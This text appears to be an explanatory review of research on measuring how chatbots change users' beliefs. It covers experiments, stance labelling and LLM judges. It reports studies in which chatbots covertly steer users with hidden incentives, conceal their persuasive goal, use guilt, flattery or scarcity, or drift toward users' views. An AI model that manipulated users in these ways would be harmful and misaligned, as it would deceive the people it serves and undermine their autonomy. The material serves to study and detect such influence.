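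Researchers can test whether politeness explains a change in stated belief by weakening the arguments while keeping the social situation the same. In one of Costello and colleagues' conditions, the model still told people that their conspiracy theory was false, but it was instructed not to use evidence or reasoning. Belief fell by 3.8 points, compared with 10.9 in the standard version. Participants who wanted to please had about as much reason to do so in both conditions, which suggests that politeness explains at most about a third of the standard effect. This estimate would be too low if people feel more obliged to give way to a good argument.

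Another check is to test whether people will give up money to act on the view they report. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. People whom the AI had tried to persuade gave about 21 pence more on average than people who had chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. Because donating costs money, it is better evidence of persuasion than moving a slider, though some people may have given the extra 21 pence to seem generous.

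*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested how much the shift in stated beliefs depends on what participants know. In the study, 1,500 UK adults talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies, and only the disclosure on the survey page varied. One group saw no label, another saw a label saying the content was AI-generated, and the third saw the same label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its persuasive goal. The server running the chatbot never received the group assignment, so the chatbot could not adapt to it.

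| What participants saw | Mean shift towards the policy |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

The label added little to what people already knew. In every group, 98% or 99% said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot, and 29.5% of those who saw no label wrongly remembered seeing one. Learning the chatbot's purpose, however, halved the shift.

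Telling participants the study's purpose reduced the shift. If they had mainly been trying to please the researchers, it should have increased the shift, so a wish to please is unlikely to explain most of the 12.6 points. The 6.3 points could have more than one explanation. Informed participants reported more counterarguing, which suggests that the disclosure made them more critical, but some may also have been unwilling to admit that a chatbot had influenced them after they had been warned that it would try.

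All three groups heard a persuasive chatbot, so the experiment measures the effect of disclosure more accurately than the chatbot's total influence. For example, if ratings would have risen by 2 points without any arguments, the chatbot's influence fell by more than half, from 10.6 points to 4.3. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also chose issues on which earlier participants had been relatively easy to persuade.

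Results differ on whether warnings reduce an AI's influence, but two experiments found no clear reduction. When Costello and colleagues told people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, belief in the conspiracy theory still fell by 9.1 points. The experiment could have missed a modest reduction, but the researchers estimated a probability of at least 97% that half or more of the effect remained. UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known* reports on a study in which about 2,500 people wrote about social issues with AI help. Warning them about the AI's bias, whether before or after the task, did not reduce the change in their attitudes.

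The warnings differed in content, which may explain some of the disagreement. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants learned that a campaign had ordered the chatbot to hide its goal, and people may resent concealment more than persuasion. The disclosure revealed both at once, so the experiment can't separate their effects. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) describes a design that partly separates them by giving one group a general warning and another the same warning plus the model's specific motives. Until such comparisons settle the matter, a measured shift is hard to interpret without the exact wording of what participants were told.

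### When the user moves the model

A user and a chatbot can end a conversation in agreement because the chatbot changed its position. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues, 2025) measured changes in both the users' and the chatbots' positions. Each of the 266 participants considered one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track children with GPS. Some read a fixed statement written by a language model, some debated a standard chatbot, and some debated a chatbot that had personal information about them.

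The participants' opinions barely changed. The model's stance shifted substantially more, towards the participant's position, which closed much of the gap between them. Personalisation made both shift more, and either party was most likely to change stance in turns where participants told personal stories.

A detector that measures only how close the user and the model end up would misjudge many conversations in which the model moves toward the user. Suppose the user starts at 70 and the model argues from a position equivalent to 20. By the end, the user is at 68 and the model is at 55. The gap has shrunk by 37 points, from 50 to 13, but the user moved only 2 of them. Tracking both positions turn by turn shows how much each one moved.

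It is also hard to credit a shift to a particular message, because each of the model's messages depends on what the user has already written. In the job example, the model's fourth message, about finding the calmer job first, was a reply to the user's remark about the mortgage. If her rating had then gone up, her own remark would have been partly responsible, because it prompted such a careful answer. Researchers can estimate the effect of the whole conversation by randomising the model's instructions at the start of a chat, but this doesn't randomise the individual messages.

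Users can shape a chatbot's answers before a conversation starts. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026) describes an audit by Princeton researchers, who sent election questions through the ChatGPT accounts of 167 people in five US states. They asked each question twice with ChatGPT's memory of the user on and twice with it off. Turning memory on changed the answers by more than the chance variation between repeats. With memory on, answers leaned towards the user's own party by 0.08 standard deviations, but this could be chance (p = 0.07), and the researchers call their analysis preliminary.

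If a chatbot's answers lean even slightly toward the views it remembers a user holding, they can mislead someone who studies logs. Users who get more conservative answers may hold more conservative views, but the views could have produced the answers. Switching memory on and off at random would show how it changes the answers, and also measuring users' beliefs would show whether the changed answers affect what users believe.

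### Why an average can't settle one user's case

The 6-point estimate from the worked comparison is an average, and very different individual effects can produce the same two group means. The model might have moved every user by 6 points. It might have moved one user in five by 30 points and left the rest unchanged. Or it might have moved half of them 20 points towards its position and the other half 8 points away from it.

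For any one user, researchers see only one of the two possible shifts. The job user heard the arguments, so her $\Delta_i(1)$ is 17 and her $\Delta_i(0)$ is unknown. Subtracting the control group's average shift of 3 points gives an estimated influence of 14, which is correct only if she would have shifted by 3 points without the arguments. Some people in a control group shift by 17 points without hearing any arguments, and she might have done the same. Researchers cannot rerun her conversation without the arguments because she has already heard them.

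Researchers can sometimes use an experiment to estimate how likely it is that the model caused a person's change. In Costello and colleagues' data, 23.1% of treated people crossed from above the midpoint of the belief scale to below it, compared with 1.5% of control participants. If about 1.5% of the treated group would have crossed anyway, then at most about one in fifteen of those who crossed would have done so without the counterarguments. The model was therefore very probably the cause for a randomly chosen person who crossed, although the 1.5% figure is based on only three people.

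The result is much weaker for shifts that are common without persuasion. If half of the treated users and 40% of the control users move up by at least 5 points, as many as four in five of the treated users who moved could have done so anyway. Small shifts in everyday conversations are probably closer to this case. Even the stronger figure is for a group and doesn't identify the one person in fifteen. It also applies to a new user only if she resembles the people in the experiment and had a similar conversation. Detecting a 17-point shift in her belief therefore doesn't show that the model caused it.

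### Paid conversations and ordinary use

The strongest persuasion results come from people who agreed to spend several minutes on a topic the researchers chose. Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments of this kind, with 18,978 conversations from 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated one of ten UK policy positions before and after a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

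In the first two experiments, the AI raised agreement by an average of 13.9 points relative to the control group. Elite debaters, including four world champions, raised it by 8.3 points. The AI's advantage seems to come largely from how much it can write in a short time, since the advantage disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to human message length and writing speed.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) tested persuasion during ordinary use by randomly assigning 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third also used an unmodified chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation.

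Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single overt conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a question with two possible answers, these shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. Because the covert chatbot always opposed the user's prior view, drift away from that view could look like persuasion. But the group with the unmodified chatbot would have drifted in the same way, so drift would not explain a difference between the groups.

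The overt conversation worked well in Kalla's sample, so the gap doesn't arise because he recruited people who were unusually hard to persuade. Concealment is also an unlikely explanation, since Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that people's views shifted less when they knew the chatbot's purpose. Two explanations remain plausible, and they have different implications.

One explanation is that the arguments rarely reached anyone. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) separates persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it, and a paid experiment guarantees that participants receive it. If the economic policy had come up for only one user in ten, and each of those users had moved by the full 0.36 standard deviations, the average would have been 0.036, almost exactly what Kalla found. On this reading, chatbots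 are as persuasive as the experiments suggest, but people seldom discuss the relevant topics with them. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that the same limit will apply more widely, because most people will still consume little political news even if AI use becomes common.

The other explanation is that arguments persuade less in ordinary use even when people read them. A remark about tariffs in the middle of help with a spreadsheet gets less attention than a 14-minute debate. Participants in paid experiments also usually give their second rating right after the chat, when the arguments are fresh. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, and among the 2,782 who responded, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36% to 42% of the immediate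 effect remained after one month. In an eight-week trial, the effects of some of the covert arguments would have had weeks to fade.

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that effects lasting for months are hard to attribute to inattention or a wish to please. That is reasonable for the 1.9 points that lasted, but it applies less to the other 11. In those cases, participants may have believed the views they reported and then forgotten them, or may never have fully believed them.

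Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and argues that strong results in studies have not translated into real-world persuasion. The lack of visible cases is weak evidence for this, because without a control group, successful persuasion is hard to distinguish from people changing their minds for other reasons. Kalla's randomised result is much better evidence, at least for one economic policy over eight weeks.

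Knowing how often the policy came up would help decide between the explanations. Researchers could encourage a random half of the users to ask about it. Comparing users who raised it on their own with those who didn't would not be enough, because the two groups differ in other ways. Lack of exposure is less of a problem with personal decisions than with economic policy, because a user who is considering leaving her job brings it up herself.

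## Labelling the user's turns

Everyday chatbot users don't rate their beliefs before and after each chat, so a researcher who has only the logs must work from what those users typed. One approach is to have a person or a language model label each of the user's messages with the stance it expresses. Labels are cruder than ratings, but researchers can apply them to conversations that ended long ago.

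### Coding a stance one message at a time

The labeller first chooses the wording of the proposition and keeps it the same throughout. "I should leave my current job for a less stressful role" is specific enough to label, but "work" is too broad because a user can dislike her work and still want to stay. Small differences in wording matter too, because the job user might already have agreed that "My job is bad for my sleep" before the model wrote anything.

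Each message then gets a label for its stance (for, against or undecided) and another for its strength. The strength label is needed to detect reinforcement, such as when a user goes from "I might leave" to "I'm definitely leaving" without changing stance.

Labellers also need a "no stance expressed" option, separate from "undecided." A user who writes "I can see it both ways" has taken a middle position, but a user who asks "How long is a normal notice period?" hasn't expressed a position at all. If labellers have to choose a side for every question and thank-you, many of their labels will be guesses.

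The stance changes at the first message whose side differs from the last side the user expressed. The labeller skips messages with no stance rather than counting them as a return to the middle. In a related scheme, counselling researchers code a client's statements as change talk or sustain talk.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019) used a similar scheme in *Persuasion for Good* for conversations in which one person asked another to donate to charity. Their labels for the person being asked include positive, neutral and negative reactions, agreeing or declining to donate, and asking about the charity. They labelled sentences instead of whole messages because about half of the messages contained more than two sentences with different meanings. A single sentence can also combine different meanings, as when a user discussing a job types "I'd love to go, but I can't afford it".

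At least two labellers should work separately on some of the same conversations, so that researchers can measure how well they agree. Wang and colleagues' four coders labelled ten conversations, discussed their disagreements and revised the scheme. They then practised on five more until Krippendorff's alpha was above 0.70 for every category, and coded the rest separately. The alpha therefore measures their agreement at the end of training, and they might have agreed less on the hundreds of conversations that followed.

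Many papers report Cohen's kappa instead, which also corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of messages on which two labellers agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each labeller used every label as often as they actually did but assigned the labels at random.

Researchers also have to decide how much of the conversation to show labellers. A labeller who has read to the end may interpret an early "maybe" in light of the final message. That is acceptable for studying old logs, but a detector meant for live conversations needs labels based only on the messages up to and including the turn being labelled.

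### How "maybe you're right" divides labellers

Two careful people could label the job conversation as follows.

| The user's message | Her rating | Labeller A | Labeller B |
|---|---|---|---|
| She hasn't slept properly since spring, but the pay is good | 40 | Against, weak | Against, weak |
| "I hadn't counted the sleep as a cost." | 60 | No stance | No stance |
| "Maybe you're right." | 64 | For, weak | No stance |
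| "I do have a mortgage, though." | 58 | Against, weak | Against, weak |
| "I'll see what's out there." | 57 | For, weak | For, weak |

The labellers agree on four of the five messages, so $p_o$ is 0.8. $p_e$, calculated from how often each labeller used each label, is 0.32, so kappa is 0.48 / 0.68, or about 0.71. Five messages are far too few for a reliable estimate, but most researchers would consider 0.71 respectable in a larger sample.

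Yet Labeller A finds that the user changed sides three times, at the third, fourth and fifth messages, while Labeller B finds one change, at the fifth. The user's own ratings crossed the midpoint once, by her second message, which both labellers labelled "no stance." Good agreement over all messages can therefore hide disagreement about when and how often the stance changed, so it makes sense to measure agreement on the change points separately.

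Both labels are defensible. The user said that the model might be right, but she gave no reason and may only have wanted to move on. A rule could settle the disagreement, for instance by counting agreement only when the user restates the proposition or says what she will do about it. This would raise kappa without showing which label was correct. The small rise in her rating at that message favours labeller B, but another user who types "Maybe you're right" may have been persuaded.

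To check a labelling rule against people's beliefs, researchers need conversations with both text and ratings. They could use the turn-by-turn ratings from PersuasionTrace to test which rule places belief changes closest to where the ratings shifted.

### Promises, donations and declared changes of mind

Some datasets avoid interpretation by taking their labels from what people did. In Wang and colleagues' dataset, PersuasionForGood, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk held 1,017 conversations in pairs. The researchers randomly chose one person in each pair to persuade the other to donate part of their pay for the task to Save the Children. Both had already filled in questionnaires about their personality, moral views, values and way of making decisions. After the chat, each privately entered an amount to donate. The researchers also labelled 300 of the conversations by hand, marking, among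 other things, ten persuader strategies such as appeals to emotion and offers to donate first.

Of the people being persuaded, 545 (54%) donated something. In 236 of the 300 hand-labelled conversations, the person agreed to donate, but 88 of those people then gave nothing and another 22 gave less than they had promised. (Wang and colleagues report the share who gave nothing as 43%, but 88 of 236 is 37%.) A detector based on what people said would count all 236 as successes, while one based on donations would count only 148 of them.

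Neither number measures belief shift, because the questionnaires did not ask people how willing they were to donate before the chat. Someone who gives to charity every month and would have donated anyway counts as persuaded, and a move from hostility to mild interest doesn't count unless the person donates. A donation also labels the whole conversation, so it can't show which message persuaded the person.

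An older source of labels is ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to a reply that changed their view. Unlike a donation or an outside labeller's judgement, a delta is the person's own report that a particular reply changed their mind. But the award is public, so it may partly reflect a wish to seem open-minded, and posters who are persuaded but never come back leave no delta. The posters also asked to be challenged, unlike most people who consult a chatbot.

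*Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (2026) compares pairs of replies to the same post. Because the post is the same, a difference in success can't come from one author being easier to persuade than another. The comparison can show which reply did better, but not how much anyone's view changed.

### When a language model does the labelling

Hand-labelling is slow, and Wang and colleagues labelled fewer than a third of their conversations. *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (Petrova, Sokol and State, 2026) used language models to label all 1,017. Three models sorted the persuaders' 10,600 messages into 41 strategies plus routine categories such as greetings. One of the three, Qwen3:30b, also labelled the other side's 10,332 messages for sentiment (negative, neutral or positive) and interest in donating (not interested, neutral or interested).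 Sentiment differs from stance, since a message can be emotionally neutral and still show that someone is considering a donation.

The labels on the persuaded person's messages were more useful than those on the persuader's. A model that used only categories of strategy predicted who would donate with an AUROC of 0.58, not far above guessing. A model that used average sentiment and interest, plus two individual strategies, reached 0.67. Part of this improvement is unsurprising because the averages include messages in which people say they will donate. Among those who did donate, interest was not significantly related to the amount.

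Only Qwen3:30b labelled sentiment and interest, so there is no measure of how often another model would have disagreed. Three models labelled the persuaders' strategies. Kappa between pairs of models ranged from 0.38 to 0.54, and all three chose the same strategy for 34.1% of messages. Qwen3:30b found attempts to induce guilt in 104 conversations, while the other two models found them in 35 and 36. Only 16 conversations were given this label by all three models.

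Even so, whichever model did the labelling, conversations in which the persuader used guilt had a donation rate about 23 percentage points lower than the rest. Noisy labels can therefore give a consistent result about a group of conversations even when they are too unreliable to judge a single one. The lower rate doesn't show that guilt puts people off, because persuaders may have turned to guilt after meeting resistance. Consistent with this, donations were rarest when guilt first appeared late in the conversation.

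LLMs' strategy labels agree with human judgements to varying degrees. An expert who reviewed 100 of the model's strategy labels accepted 84, but a reviewer may accept a plausible label that they would not have chosen. When Petrova and colleagues compared the model's labels with Wang and colleagues' human labels, kappa was 0.507, even after they had reduced both schemes to three broad classes. Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, found a kappa of 0.33 between GPT-4 and a human who labelled strategies in the same dataset. Strategy may be harder to label than stance, so these figures don't show how well a model would do on "for" and "against." Researchers who use an LLM judge to label stance need to compare its labels with human labels themselves.

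### Dialogues written by models and screenwriters

In DailyPersuasion, language models wrote both sides of each conversation. According to *PersuasiveToM* (2025), a benchmark that uses these dialogues, the person being persuaded starts with a different desire from the persuader's and ends by agreeing to the proposal or considering it. Because this change is part of the design, a detector that labelled every conversation "persuaded" would be right about most of the dataset.

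Jaipersaud and colleagues wanted to test detectors on both DailyPersuasion and PersuasionForGood, so they had GPT-4.1 write additional conversations in which persuasion fails. This balances the classes, but if most of the failures come from one writer and most of the successes from another, a detector can score well by recognising the writer's style.

GPT-4's labels also served as the correct answers for DailyPersuasion, after a hand check of 50 random conversations found a kappa of 0.80. If the two outcomes were about equally common, this means agreement on 45 of the 50, with a 95% confidence interval for kappa of roughly 0.63 to 0.97. The check makes the labels plausible, but a detector tested against them is still marked right when it repeats GPT-4's mistakes and wrong when it corrects them.

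Synthetic conversations also tend to be structured differently from human ones. Those in DailyPersuasion go straight to the persuasion, and the last reply usually makes the outcome clear. People in PersuasionForGood make small talk first and say goodbye afterwards. Using probes, Jaipersaud and colleagues found persuasive cues mostly in the middle of the human conversations, but in the last one or two turns of the synthetic ones. A detector developed on synthetic text could learn to rely on a concession at the end, which a reply like "I'll see what's out there" doesn't clearly provide.

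Other datasets label manipulation but not the response to it. In *ChatbotManip* (Contro, Deol and colleagues, 2025), language models played both the chatbot and the user, and people labelled the conversations for manipulation and for particular tactics. *MentalManip* (2024) contains film dialogue labelled by annotators, with profanity replaced by milder language to protect them. Shen and colleagues list both datasets as not validated against human belief change, and found in their own tests that scores for manipulative language were barely correlated with rated shifts in belief.

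Researchers could add stance labels to the other speaker's lines, and a detector could learn from them how people express agreement in writing. The labels would not show how often real people agree or whether they mean it, because the lines come from simulated users and film characters. A language model generates a simulated user's concession because it is a likely continuation, and a screenwriter has a character concede because the plot requires it.

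### BeliefShift's scripted users

A conversation that shows no change in a user's beliefs may be one of many, so Myakala and colleagues built BeliefShift to follow users across repeated sessions. It contains 2,400 trajectories of 10 to 50 sessions each, divided equally among health, politics, personal values and product preferences. Each trajectory starts from a profile of the user's initial stances. A script then determines what happens in each session: the user's belief stays the same, new evidence changes it, the user contradicts something they said earlier, or the conversation puts pressure on the belief without offering evidence.

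The users are simulated. Trained annotators wrote 40% of the trajectories by following the script, and a language model wrote the other 60%. The gaps of at least 24 hours between sessions are also simulated. Myakala and colleagues acknowledge that the trajectories don't capture how unpredictable real people are, and suggest using real logs in future versions.

Human annotators read each session along with a log of any new facts that came up in it, then scored the user's stance on five to eight aspects of the topic, from −1 to +1. For health, these aspects include trust in institutions and views on vaccines. If the annotators' agreement on a trajectory (alpha) was below 0.65, a senior annotator reviewed it. The scores describe the user's stance at the end of a session, so they can't show which message changed it.

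The benchmark has three tracks. Temporal Belief Consistency tests whether a model keeps up with a user's changing stance, and Contradiction Detection tests whether it notices conflicts between sessions. In the Evidence-Driven Revision track, the model has to distinguish changes that rest on new facts from those that don't. This is the difference between revision and drift, and the paper's Evidence Sensitivity Index is meant to measure it:

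$$\text{ESI} = \frac{1}{|S_e|}\sum_{t \in S_e} \mathbb{1}\!\left[\lVert \hat{b}_t - \hat{b}_{t-1} \rVert_2 > \theta\right] - \frac{1}{|S_d|}\sum_{t \in S_d} \mathbb{1}\!\left[\lVert \hat{b}_t - \hat{b}_{t-1} \rVert_2 > \theta\right]$$

$S_e$ is the set of sessions in which the script supplies evidence, and $S_d$ is the set in which it supplies only pressure. $\hat{b}_t$ is the model's estimate of the user's stances after session $t$. The indicator term is 1 when that estimate has moved by more than $\theta$, which the researchers set at 0.15, and 0 otherwise. The index is the share of evidence sessions in which the estimate moved by more than $\theta$, minus the same share for pressure sessions. It runs from −1 to +1, and higher is supposed to be better.

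Among seven models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest index, +0.63, when it could also read relevant earlier sessions. GPT-4o scored +0.42 and the smallest Llama model +0.19.

### Whether the index separates revision from drift

The formula doesn't use the annotators' scores, so a model's index falls when it correctly records a user's real drift. Suppose a trajectory has ten evidence sessions and ten pressure sessions, and the user's stance moves in eight of the evidence sessions and six of the pressure sessions. A model that records every move correctly has an index of 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. A model that records the eight revisions but misses all six cases of drift has an index of 0.8. The index therefore ranks these two models in the wrong order for detecting drift.

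Myakala and colleagues could answer that the user's true stance shouldn't change significantly in the pressure sessions, as they write elsewhere. The index would then check for false alarms, because any large change in the model's estimate would be an error. But the pressure sessions would contain no drift to detect, so a high score would show only that the model's estimate stays stable when the user's stance hasn't changed.

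The threshold also adds some noise. With six aspects, a difference of 0.07 on each is enough to exceed the 0.15 threshold, and 0.07 is a small step on a scale from −1 to +1. A model estimates the user's stances from one transcript at a time, without access to earlier sessions, so ordinary variation between two estimates could be counted as a change of belief. The researchers found that the ranking of the models stayed the same for thresholds from 0.05 to 0.35. This supports the comparison between models but doesn't show that the counted changes were real.

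The paper also overinterprets the scores. It describes a low or negative index as a sign that a model's own bias influences users more than evidence does, but the models were estimating someone else's beliefs from finished transcripts. Their estimates may be weak evidence of how they would treat a user in conversation.

The index also depends on a script that divides the sessions into evidence and pressure, which real logs don't have. The annotators' log of new facts is easier to reuse. A labeller who marks a change of stance could also record what new reason came before it, who supplied it and whether the user mentioned it. In the job conversation, the user mentions a specific reason in "I hadn't counted the sleep as a cost". "Maybe you're right" comes after the model claims, without giving a source, that most people who move to calmer work wish they had gone sooner. That claim belongs in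 the log as evidence only if it is true, but BeliefShift codes evidence as yes or no, with no option for a claim that nobody has checked.

Even a complete log shows only that a reason was available, not that it caused the user to change position. An experiment can test this by randomly assigning people to receive either new reasons or only repeated pressure. Costello and colleagues came close to this when they compared their standard chatbot with one that rejected the conspiracy theory without using evidence. Labelling the turns in such an experiment would show whether people who change position under pressure alone word their concessions differently from people who have heard a reason.

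## Predicting the shift from the transcript

A label such as "for, weak" doesn't give the size of a shift. To estimate the size without a final rating, researchers can use an LLM judge, a language model prompted to label or score a conversation. The judge receives the proposition, the user's first rating and the transcript, and predicts the user's final rating. The predicted belief shift is that prediction minus the first rating. For the job user, whose first rating was 40, a prediction of 65 gives a predicted shift of +25, compared with an actual shift of +17.

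Shen and colleagues prompted their judges to write two to four sentences about how the conversation had probably affected the person, citing specific moments, and then give a whole number from 0 to 100. A human reviewer can check these sentences, although they may not reflect how the model produced its number. Generating them also means that a judge takes more compute to run than a probe.

### Everyday advice with a hidden incentive

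Testing a judge requires conversations where the user's real final ratings are known. Shen and colleagues collected 1,035 of them in a dataset called PUPPET, each with a different participant from the US or UK. Participants first chose a question people might ask a chatbot about their career, money, privacy, health or relationships, such as "Should I start investing?" They answered a long questionnaire about their background, personality and values, then rated a related proposition and their confidence in that rating. For the investing question, the proposition was that investing more money is generally beneficial, even in high-risk investments. After a conversation of five to ten turns with GPT-4o, they gave both ratings again.

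The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of six conditions. In four of them, GPT-4o had secret instructions to steer the user. A harmful incentive served the system's owner, for instance by encouraging unnecessary spending, and a prosocial one served the user, for instance by pointing out cheaper options. In the other two, GPT-4o had no hidden incentive and was supposed to give balanced pros and cons. Each of the three kinds of instruction was used in two conditions, and in one of the two, GPT-4o also received the participant's profile and was told to tailor its answers.

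Before each message in the steering conditions, the software offered GPT-4o three randomly chosen tactics. One was an emotional appeal such as guilt or flattery, one exploited attention (for example, by suggesting an offer was scarce), and one applied social pressure. GPT-4o could use one or none.

Ratings rose by an average of only 3.3 points because many fell while others rose. The average change, regardless of direction, was almost 16 points. People in the harmful-incentive conditions had about twice the odds of moving towards the harmful belief as the comparison group. When the researchers repeated the study with 115 new participants and Gemini 2.5 Flash as the assistant, the average change was almost the same, so the size of the shifts doesn't seem to be specific to GPT-4o.

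### Manipulative wording and actual change

Shen and colleagues compared people's ratings with nine manipulation and persuasion scores from four earlier projects, including one on courtroom transcripts and one on film dialogue. Eight of the scores had correlations between −0.05 and 0.04 with the absolute size of the shift. The ninth, a 1-to-5 rating of overall persuasiveness, had the only significant correlation, 0.137. Squaring that shows the rating accounted for roughly 2% of the variation in how people ranked by size of shift.

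The paper gives two conflicting sources for the persuasiveness rating. Its results table lists the rating under PersuSafety, a benchmark by Liu and colleagues, but its text attributes the rating to Jaipersaud and colleagues. The table is probably right, since the paper's overview of earlier work also attributes PersuSafety to Liu and colleagues.

Manipulative wording doesn't always predict belief shift, because other things also affect the user. A manipulation detector gives a remark like "Most people who move to calmer work wish they had gone sooner" the same score no matter who reads it, but one reader may find it decisive and another may have heard it too often to care. A third may notice the pressure and move the other way, which counts as a large shift when the measure ignores direction. Accurate and balanced advice can also change a person's mind without any manipulation.

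The test was also hard for several of the detectors because they output only yes or no, which can't distinguish a shift of 5 points from one of 50. Two thirds of the conditions encouraged GPT-4o to use manipulative tactics, so a detector could correctly output "yes" for many conversations that had very different effects.

Shen and colleagues similarly defend the detectors. The earlier projects set out to find deceptive language, manipulation tactics or unethical persuasion, which Shen and colleagues consider valuable aims in themselves. They object to treating the scores as measures of what happened to the user.

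A language model had difficulty recognising the hidden incentive. Two trained annotators rated a small sample of conversations from 1 to 5 for how much the assistant pursued a hidden incentive. Their final ratings averaged 4.5 in the four steering conditions and 1.4 in the neutral ones. An LLM judge given the same instructions averaged 2.2 and 1.2, so it also rated the steering conditions higher, but by a much smaller margin than the annotators did.

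### Four judges against a guess of "no change"

When Shen and colleagues asked language models to predict the final rating directly, the models did much better than the manipulation detectors. The table below shows the results for judges that saw the proposition, the first rating and the conversation, but not the participant's profile. RMSE, or root mean square error, is the square root of the average squared error, so it gives large misses more weight than the average error does. The last row, calculated from the paper's figures, is for a detector that predicts no change for anyone.

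| Judge | Correlation with real shift | Average error | RMSE | Average predicted shift (real: +3.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 14.3 | 20.0 | +2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.44 | 16.6 | 21.9 | +6.1 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 0.41 | 15.9 | 21.3 | +5.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.38 | 15.6 | 21.3 | +3.2 |
| "No change" for everyone | undefined | about 15.8 | about 22.6 | 0 |

The average error in the last row is the average absolute shift, which the paper's appendices give as 15.7 points in one place and 15.8 in another. GPT-4o, the best judge, improved on a guess of "no change" by about 1.4 points, or 9%. DeepSeek and Gemini did about as well as that guess, and Llama did worse.

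Llama's predictions had a correlation of 0.44 with the real shifts, but they were less accurate on average than predicting "no change" for every user. To see how both can be true, suppose four users start at 40, three stay there and the fourth ends at 57. A judge that predicts final scores of 44 for the first three and 50 for the fourth has a perfect correlation with the real shifts, because it gives the three who stayed the same prediction and the one who moved a higher one. But its average error is 4.75 (from errors of 4, 4, 4 and 7), while the average error for "no change" is 4.25. The median shift in PUPPET was close to zero, which makes "no change" hard to beat on average error.

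All four judges had a lower RMSE than a guess of zero shift for every user. The signed shifts had a mean of 3.3 and a standard deviation of 22.4, so always guessing zero gives an RMSE of √(3.3² + 22.4²), or about 22.6. The judges caught some of the large shifts, which lowered their RMSE more than their small errors about people who didn't move raised it. The judges are therefore more useful for finding the users who moved most than their average errors suggest. But if predicted and real shifts followed a bell-shaped distribution, a correlation of 0.46 would mean putting two random users in the right order only about 65% of the time.

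Shen and colleagues' results don't support the general claim in their abstract that the models systematically underestimate how strongly people's beliefs move. Gemini and Llama predicted average shifts well above the real one, and DeepSeek was almost exactly right. Even GPT-4o's low average doesn't show that it predicted smaller movements, because the averages are signed. Predictions of +30 for half the users and −26 for the other half would also average +2.

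The researchers also recommend better calibration, meaning correcting a judge's tendency to guess too high or too low, which would help Llama more than GPT-4o. After the best possible linear correction, the RMSE is $\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the real shifts and $r$ is the correlation. This gives about 20.2 for Llama, down from 21.9, and 19.9 for GPT-4o, barely below its original 20.0. Most of GPT-4o's error therefore comes from differences between users that it failed to detect, and some of those may not appear in the transcript. For instance, imprecise use of the slider adds changes that no judge could predict from the text.

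GPT-4o did best when the assistant had a harmful incentive and access to the user's profile, with a correlation of 0.54. All four judges did worst when the assistant had a prosocial incentive and access to the profile, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.34. Shen and colleagues suggest that overt persuasion is easier to detect. But for three of the four judges, the size of the errors did not differ significantly between conditions. The correlations could therefore have differed because shifts varied more in some conditions, which raises a correlation even if the errors stay the same size.

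Llama was the exception, making larger errors when the incentive was harmful because it overestimated how far people's beliefs shifted. Researchers could use a judge to estimate influence by subtracting the average predicted shift in control conversations from the average in persuasive ones. If the judge overestimated shifts only when the persuasion looked harmful, the result would include influence that didn't occur.

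### Why profiles helped so little

In a second test, the judges also received the participant's age, education, income, personality scores, moral values and attitudes to AI. DeepSeek's correlation rose from 0.38 to 0.42, but the other three judges' correlations barely changed, and GPT-4o's fell slightly.

A likely reason is that the first rating already contains much of what a profile could reveal. Knowing that someone is cautious and has a low income might help a judge guess what she thinks of risky investments. Once the judge has her first rating of the proposition, a 20, the profile can help only by indicating how easily that rating will change, and the conversation probably gives better evidence of that.

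Pohl, Mehta and colleagues found the same pattern with newer models in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026). Their 391 UK participants rated their stance on universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs, read three Reddit comments about each topic, and rated their stance again on a five-point scale. Six models then predicted each participant's second rating. Demographic and personality profiles had no consistent effect on accuracy, but without the first rating, the models could not reproduce either the starting stances or the later ones.

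With the first rating, the average error ranged from 0.64 points for Gemini 3 Flash to 0.90 for Llama-3.3-70B. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 were in between, so the larger or more expensive model was not always the better predictor. A judge can also be accurate about a group but wrong about most of the people in it. GPT-5-Mini's predictions had a bias of only 0.01 points across the group, but its typical error for an individual was 0.82.

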